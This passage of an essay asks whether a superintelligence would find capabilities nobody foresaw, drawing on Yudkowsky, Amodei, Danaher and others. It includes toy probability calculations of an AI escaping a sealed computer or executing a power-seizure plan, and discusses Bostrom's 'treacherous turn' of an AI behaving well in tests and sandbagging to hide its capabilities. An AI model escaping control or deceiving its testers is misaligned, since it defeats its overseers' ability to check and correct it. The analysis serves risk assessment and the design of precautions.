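| AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Timing | Yes | Partly: people prove theorems, though not this one | No visible route to a proof | Mathematicians and forecasters |

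In seven of the nine cases, people already had the goal but didn't know how to reach it. Most of those who wrongly said something couldn't be done said so because they knew of no way to do it. People who doubted flight instead relied on a limit that was real for some designs but didn't apply to the one that worked. Nobody in any of the cases broke a general law of physics that an expert had applied correctly.

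The argument from past surprise usually starts with an expert who wrongly said something was impossible. Experts can deny only what someone has already proposed, so none of these cases is an example of an unknown unknown, however many we collect. The middle conclusion has to rest on the few discoveries that, like X-rays, nobody had anticipated.

The list of surprises in kind may be too short. People who collect surprises look for a famous person who said "impossible", and a surprise in kind has no such person to quote. The seven-to-two split therefore isn't an estimate of how often each type occurs.

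### What the middle conclusion takes for granted

Even if surprises keep happening, it does not follow that a superintelligence would have capabilities nobody has foreseen. Three further claims have to be true:

1. There are capabilities left to discover that nobody has thought of.
2. Greater intelligence would find some of them, without having to wait as long as people do for time, experiments and industry.
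3. The superintelligence would get to them before people did.

The safest of these claims is that something is left to discover. It is false only if people have already imagined everything that physics allows, and anyone who believed that in 1890 had been proved wrong by 1895. The known laws of physics also allow far more arrangements of matter than anyone could examine.

On his blog, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith suggests another source of discoveries. Researchers spent decades looking for the principles behind human conversation and made little progress. Then language models learned to converse, although nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith uses the term "cloud laws" for regularities that a machine can use but that are too complicated for one person to grasp or explain to another. He wonders whether plasmas, turbulent air and economies follow cloud laws too. If they do,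 machines might control things that people cannot. But fusion researchers have wanted for decades to control plasmas, so many of the results would be method surprises.

It is less clear how much is left to discover. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a scenario in which people have already made the easy discoveries. Engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it achieves much less than he did. Each tenfold increase in effort adds only the same fixed amount to the results, and a million copies of the AI are not worth what they cost. Yudkowsky does not expect this scenario, but even if it were true, some unforeseen capabilities could remain.

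### Intelligence, experiments and industry

People disagree most about whether greater intelligence would find new capabilities quickly. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) discusses a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk. She expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop something like molecular nanotechnology, or spacecraft that approach the speed of light, within a year or two.

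Denain and Ho split the forecast into two parts. They find it quite plausible that AIs will improve very quickly once they automate AI research, but whether those AIs could then build such technologies in a couple of years depends on how hard the technologies are to develop. A nuclear weapon, for example, is much harder to develop than an axe. Denain and Ho complain that people have thought a lot about how good AIs might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are.

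Denain and Ho propose picking one technology and defining it exactly, then stating what the AIs can do, including how many there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control. The last step is to estimate how long those AIs would need. Denain and Ho know of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks.

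Denain and Ho cite two successful predictions in reply to some critics who say that the future is too uncertain for such estimates. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel. Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio and television through satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before anyone did it. Denain and Ho admit that they chose these examples to fit their case, and that it is easier to show that something can be built than to say when it will exist.

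Other critics say that nobody can model a superintelligence, but Denain and Ho reply that nobody needs to. They argue that if a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build molecular assemblers within a few years, then a billion cleverer ones surely could too. This reasoning sets a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do, but no upper limit, because cleverer AIs might succeed where expert-level ones fail. It also works only for technologies that somebody can define in advance, such as assemblers, where it could settle much of the dispute.

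In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei recommends asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and over what period. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which more pilots would not help. He thinks five things can hold back even a very intelligent agent: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells grow at their own pace, for instance, and particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei expects intelligence to get around most of these obstacles in time, but not the laws of physics.

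He is more hopeful about biology, where he thinks many more talented researchers could make the major discoveries at least ten times as fast. His evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and that many could have come years earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

Some of that delay, however, was spent on necessary experiments. In 2007 researchers infected yoghurt-making bacteria with viruses and showed that CRISPR defended the bacteria against them. In 2011 others found an RNA molecule that CRISPR's cutting enzyme needs. A cleverer biologist in 1987 might have chosen these experiments sooner, but could not have skipped them. Similarly, Arthur Goodspeed, a physicist in Philadelphia, accidentally made an X-ray photograph in 1890 and could not explain it. A sharper observer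 might have discovered X-rays five years before Röntgen, but would still have needed a discharge tube.

Mathematics needs less equipment. Until the 1970s, nearly everyone who used codes assumed that two people had to agree on a key in private before they could exchange secret messages. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to agree on a key while an eavesdropper hears every word. It works like this:

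1. Anna and Ben openly choose the numbers 23 and 5.
2. Anna secretly picks 6. She works out 5⁶, divides it by 23 and announces the remainder, 8.
3. Ben secretly picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵ and announces 19.
4. Anna works out 19⁶ and Ben works out 8¹⁵. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which is their key.

The eavesdropper has heard 23, 5, 8 and 19. Anyone can find the key by trial and error when the numbers are this small, but if they are well chosen and hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to find it on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

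A reader's comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a LessWrong transcript, says that Diffie had been certain public-key cryptography was impossible, but kept thinking about it because he had heard that another researcher, Ralph Merkle, disagreed. British intelligence staff had already found a method in secret. The arithmetic was centuries old, so a clever enough person could have found the method long before, though it would have had little use without computers.

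Another reader there compares steam engines with atomic bombs. Thomas Savery patented a steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot published the theory of how efficient such engines can be, and engineers improved the early engines mostly by trial and error. The makers of the atomic bomb had the theory first, and their first test succeeded. The comparison suggests that a good theory can replace many experiments, but the reader goes too far in calling the first bombs close to the physical optimum, since the Hiroshima bomb split less than 2% of its uranium.

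Knowing the theory behind a technology does not remove the need for factories to produce it. The Manhattan Project spent about nine-tenths of its money on building plants and producing uranium and plutonium. *The industrial explosion* argues that rapid growth in physical production would start later and go more slowly than rapid growth in AI. Millions of copies of a new AI could run at once, but it would take years to make millions of robots.

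*Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work* makes a related point with an economic model in which physical work and intelligence each need the other. A simple version shows the effect. Let P be the amount of physical capacity, I the amount of intelligence, and output:

2PI/(P + I)

If P and I are both 1, output is 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to only about 1.8, and no amount of intelligence raises it to 2. This limit assumes that P stays fixed. If a machine discovered a cheaper way to make robots, P would rise and so would the limit. The model therefore limits what intelligence can produce with given equipment, but not what it can discover.

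Intelligence itself may also have a ceiling. Noahpinion quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder. At some point the ball is nearly a sphere, and further work hardly improves it. He grants that individual people are not quite at that point, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory. In mathematics, at least, this year's proofs suggest that there was a good deal of room to improve on what people had managed.

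Even people who expect AI to transform the world soon allow for delays. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, both sides in the debate about how fast AI will improve itself mostly agree that a series of experiments will still take time. For example, an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

A superintelligence would therefore probably find new capabilities soonest in fields like mathematics and software, where thinking and computing can do most of the testing, and more slowly where a test requires a living animal or a new factory. This also affects whether it would find them first, because people searching with the help of other AIs would have more time to catch up in fields where everyone has to wait for the same experiments.

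### Returns on unknown unknowns

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper is mainly about whether an AI could keep using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. One short section, "Returns on Unknown Unknowns", is about powers that nobody saw coming. It opens with an analogy he calls important but dangerous. People today can do things that would have been magic in the eleventh century, and chimpanzees cannot comprehend humans, although the two species have fairly similar brains. By analogy, a faster or better mind might be able to do almost anything.

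Yudkowsky cautions that although our physics may be wrong somewhere, this does not make any particular error likely. New laws can also rule out things that once seemed possible, as the speed-of-light limit did. He doubts that even a superintelligence could travel back to our time, because the present is not full of time travellers.

His main argument is that a superintelligence would look for the good possibilities among those unknown to us and avoid the bad ones. For example, it would have no interest in signing a contract that costs a penny and can lose a quadrillion dollars. In his view, our ignorance should therefore usually raise our estimate of what a superintelligence can achieve.

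Suppose an unexplored option is equally likely to gain $10 or lose $10. Someone who has to accept it unseen gains nothing on average, while someone who can check first accepts it only if it will gain money, and so gains $5 on average. If the stakes are $100, that average rises to $50, so greater uncertainty helps anyone who can check. This advantage disappears if the only way to check is to accept the option, which is why the dispute about experiments matters here too.

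Having many options also raises the chance of success. Suppose a superintelligence wants to get out of a sealed computer and can try 100 strategies that nobody has explored, each with an independent 1% chance of working. The chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one works is about 63%. An expert who examined any one strategy would be right to say that it would almost certainly fail, but the machine would still be more likely than not to get out.

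The figure is much lower if the strategies are correlated. Perhaps they all depend on whether the guards are open to persuasion. Say there is a 10% chance that they are, in which case each strategy has a 10% chance of working, and otherwise every strategy fails. Each strategy still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now:

0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰) ≈ 10%

The machine's chance of getting out also falls if strategies take time to develop or failures risk detection. If the strategies are again independent, but each takes a week to develop and the machine has only 20 weeks, it can try 20 of them and has an 18% chance of getting out. If it has time for all 100, but each failure carries a 5% risk that the owners notice and shut it down, its chance is about 17%.

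Defenders also make discoveries. If they find and block half of the 100 strategies beforehand, the machine's chance of success falls from 63% to 39%, and if they block 90, it falls to about 10%. But they would probably find the obvious ones first, leaving the machine with the ones people are worst at seeing.

With 1,000 independent strategies, the machine would be almost certain to get out. Nobody knows how many strategies there are or how likely each is to work, so none of these figures is a forecast. But the calculation shows that owners are not safe just because each strategy they examine is unlikely to work. They need a precaution that covers many strategies at once, such as allowing the machine to answer only yes or no.

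Yudkowsky draws three lessons from unknown unknowns: an AI might improve faster than he expects, attempts to set limits on something smarter than us are unreliable, and people will probably get only one chance to build such an AI safely. He says he already believed all three. In a footnote, he insists that his case for an intelligence explosion is meant to stand without appealing to unknown unknowns.

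He also sees a serious fault in such appeals, which is that they seem impossible to defeat. He points out that an argument nobody could defeat is "insensitive to reality". If there were no hidden powers to find, people ought to be able to learn that, but he admits he isn't sure how. One partial remedy is to record whether AIs produce more surprises in kind as they become more capable. If they went far beyond the best people in many fields without producing any, the middle conclusion would look much less likely.

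The strong conclusion, that such powers would defeat human defences, also requires that the superintelligence could use those powers with the time and equipment it had, against people who might have other AIs to help them.

### The comparison with sceptical theism

The worry about arguments that nothing could defeat has a parallel in the philosophy of religion. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) begins with the problem of evil. A good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if it were necessary for some greater good. William Rowe imagined a deer suffering unseen in a forest fire. He argued that because the suffering seems pointless, it probably is, and that this is evidence that God does not exist.

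Sceptical theists reject the inference that an evil is probably pointless because it seems pointless. They hold that God may have reasons we can't understand, and that we have no good reason to think the goods and evils we know of are representative of all there are.

Danaher finds the same move in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Critics had suggested keeping a new AI in a closed simulated environment, testing it repeatedly, and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom answered that an unfriendly AI might behave well to be let out, and show its real aims only when nobody could stop it. He called this the "treacherous turn". Such an AI might also fail hard tests on purpose to hide how capable it was. In Danaher's view, this means that good behaviour in tests no longer supports the belief that the AI is safe.

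Critics of sceptical theism say it leads to moral paralysis. Anyone who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding should obviously help. But a sceptical theist must allow that the child's suffering may serve some greater good, and so should be unsure what to do. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn creates a similar problem, though only for beliefs about AI. If an AI can hide its intelligence, one may already be doing so. In 2015, he gave Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson as examples.

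Danaher describes two possible outcomes and does not choose between them. One is that Bostrom's idea leads to absurd beliefs, so people should drop or revise it and keep trusting careful tests. Danaher compares the idea with David Hume's argument that past sunrises cannot prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, which people rightly ignore in everyday life. The other is that Bostrom is right, so people should be far more worried than even he seems to be, stop all AI research, and hope that no existing system has already deceived them.

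Danaher acknowledges that the two cases differ in a way that favours the second outcome. If God made everything, then everything we observe is some evidence of what God intends, whereas we would observe an AI only in a few contrived tests.

A defender of Bostrom can answer that the treacherous turn involves nothing beyond our grasp, because its motive is familiar. A restaurant that knows when the inspector is coming will clean its kitchen that morning, so a city can prefer surprise visits without being an extreme sceptic. Hume's argument gives no comparable reason to doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow.

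The defender can also argue that tests are useful despite the treacherous turn. Suppose the makers of an AI think there is an 80% chance that it is safe, a 15% chance that it is unsafe and clumsy, and a 5% chance that it is unsafe and deceptive. Suppose also that a safe or deceptive AI passes each test 99% of the time, while a clumsy one passes half the time. A clumsy AI then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten tests. After ten passes, the probabilities are about 94% for safe, 6% for deceptive, and almost zero for clumsy.

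Another thousand passes would hardly change those figures, because the safe AI and the deceptive one are equally likely to pass. The tests were worth doing, but the makers now need a different kind of evidence, such as tests the AI cannot recognise or a look at its internal workings. Bostrom thinks a clever enough AI might disguise its internal workings too. The makers can still act despite this uncertainty, but they should not rely on the tests alone.

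Danaher's comparison also applies to confidence that a machine is secure. Seeing no way for it to escape is a good reason to think there probably isn't one only if people would be likely to notice a way out. Someone who looks into a garage and sees no car can conclude that there is no car, but not that there are no ants. Checking the two possible replies of a machine that can only say yes or no is like looking for the car, while checking every message that might influence a guard is more like looking for the ants.

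### Unknown unknowns on both sides

People who think the danger is exaggerated also appeal to unknown unknowns. Some argue that anyone who confidently predicts disaster is claiming to know far too much. Astronomers can predict an asteroid impact because orbits are simple and well understood, but nobody understands superintelligent machines, or how societies would respond to them, nearly as well. Some admirers of the philosopher Karl Popper go further and think it irrational to put any probability on events so far beyond the evidence.

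These critics have a point, because a machine can meet unknown obstacles as well as unknown opportunities. Suppose a plan to seize power has ten steps, each with a 10% chance of meeting an unforeseen obstacle. The chance that no step meets one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A superintelligence could prefer plans with fewer steps and prepare alternatives, so it would still have some advantage, as Yudkowsky's argument about choice implies. But ignorance alone is a poor reason to be nearly certain of either disaster or safety.

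Some people use the prospect of greater intelligence to set aside particular limits. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Sayash Kapoor and other writers who expect AI to advance much more slowly. It predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overturn their "well it can't possibly do this" calculations. The group defends the forecast of self-improvement separately. If that forecast is right, the reply is a reasonable answer to limits based on what AI has managed so far, but not to limits such as the conservation of energy.

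In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI and Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, debate what someone in 1800 could have known about nuclear weapons. They imagine an alien who announces that wholly new physics will one day let people build a bomb that can destroy a city, and they ask how likely that bomb would be to destroy the earth.

Shah would start from how often past technologies made a comparable leap. If about one in twenty had, he would put the chance for the bomb at 5% and revise it as he learned more. Bensinger replies that the history of boats and buildings is almost no guide to the power of a completely new kind of bomb. He thinks even a little reasoning about the physics, however uncertain, would be more useful, and that nobody in 1800 could have been confident that the earth would survive.

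In the comments, one reader argued that people in 1800 could have done better than that. Meteors and volcanoes had not set off a reaction that consumed the planet, so a new bomb probably would not either. A second reader answered that everything observed by 1800 was consistent with a world in which any nuclear explosion would ignite its surroundings. The first replied that the information was already available in light and in the colours that metals give a flame, and that a superintelligence could have worked out quantum mechanics from it. The second did not see the relevance, because Bensinger had been talking about ordinary scientists who lacked the physics, just as we lack a science of general intelligence.

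The first reader then correctly objected to how people use such comparisons. The ignorance of people in an earlier period does not refute everyone who claims to know more today. If ignorance in 1800 were enough to discredit a claim made today, it would discredit the conservation of energy, which nobody had established by then.

The comparison with 1800 works only against claims that depend on something we still don't know. In 1800, any claim about the bomb depended on the physics of the nucleus, which was unknown. The claim that no message could ever manipulate a careful guard also depends on something unknown, because psychologists have no theory from which to derive it. The comparison doesn't work against the claim that no machine will run without a source of energy, which follows from physics we already know.
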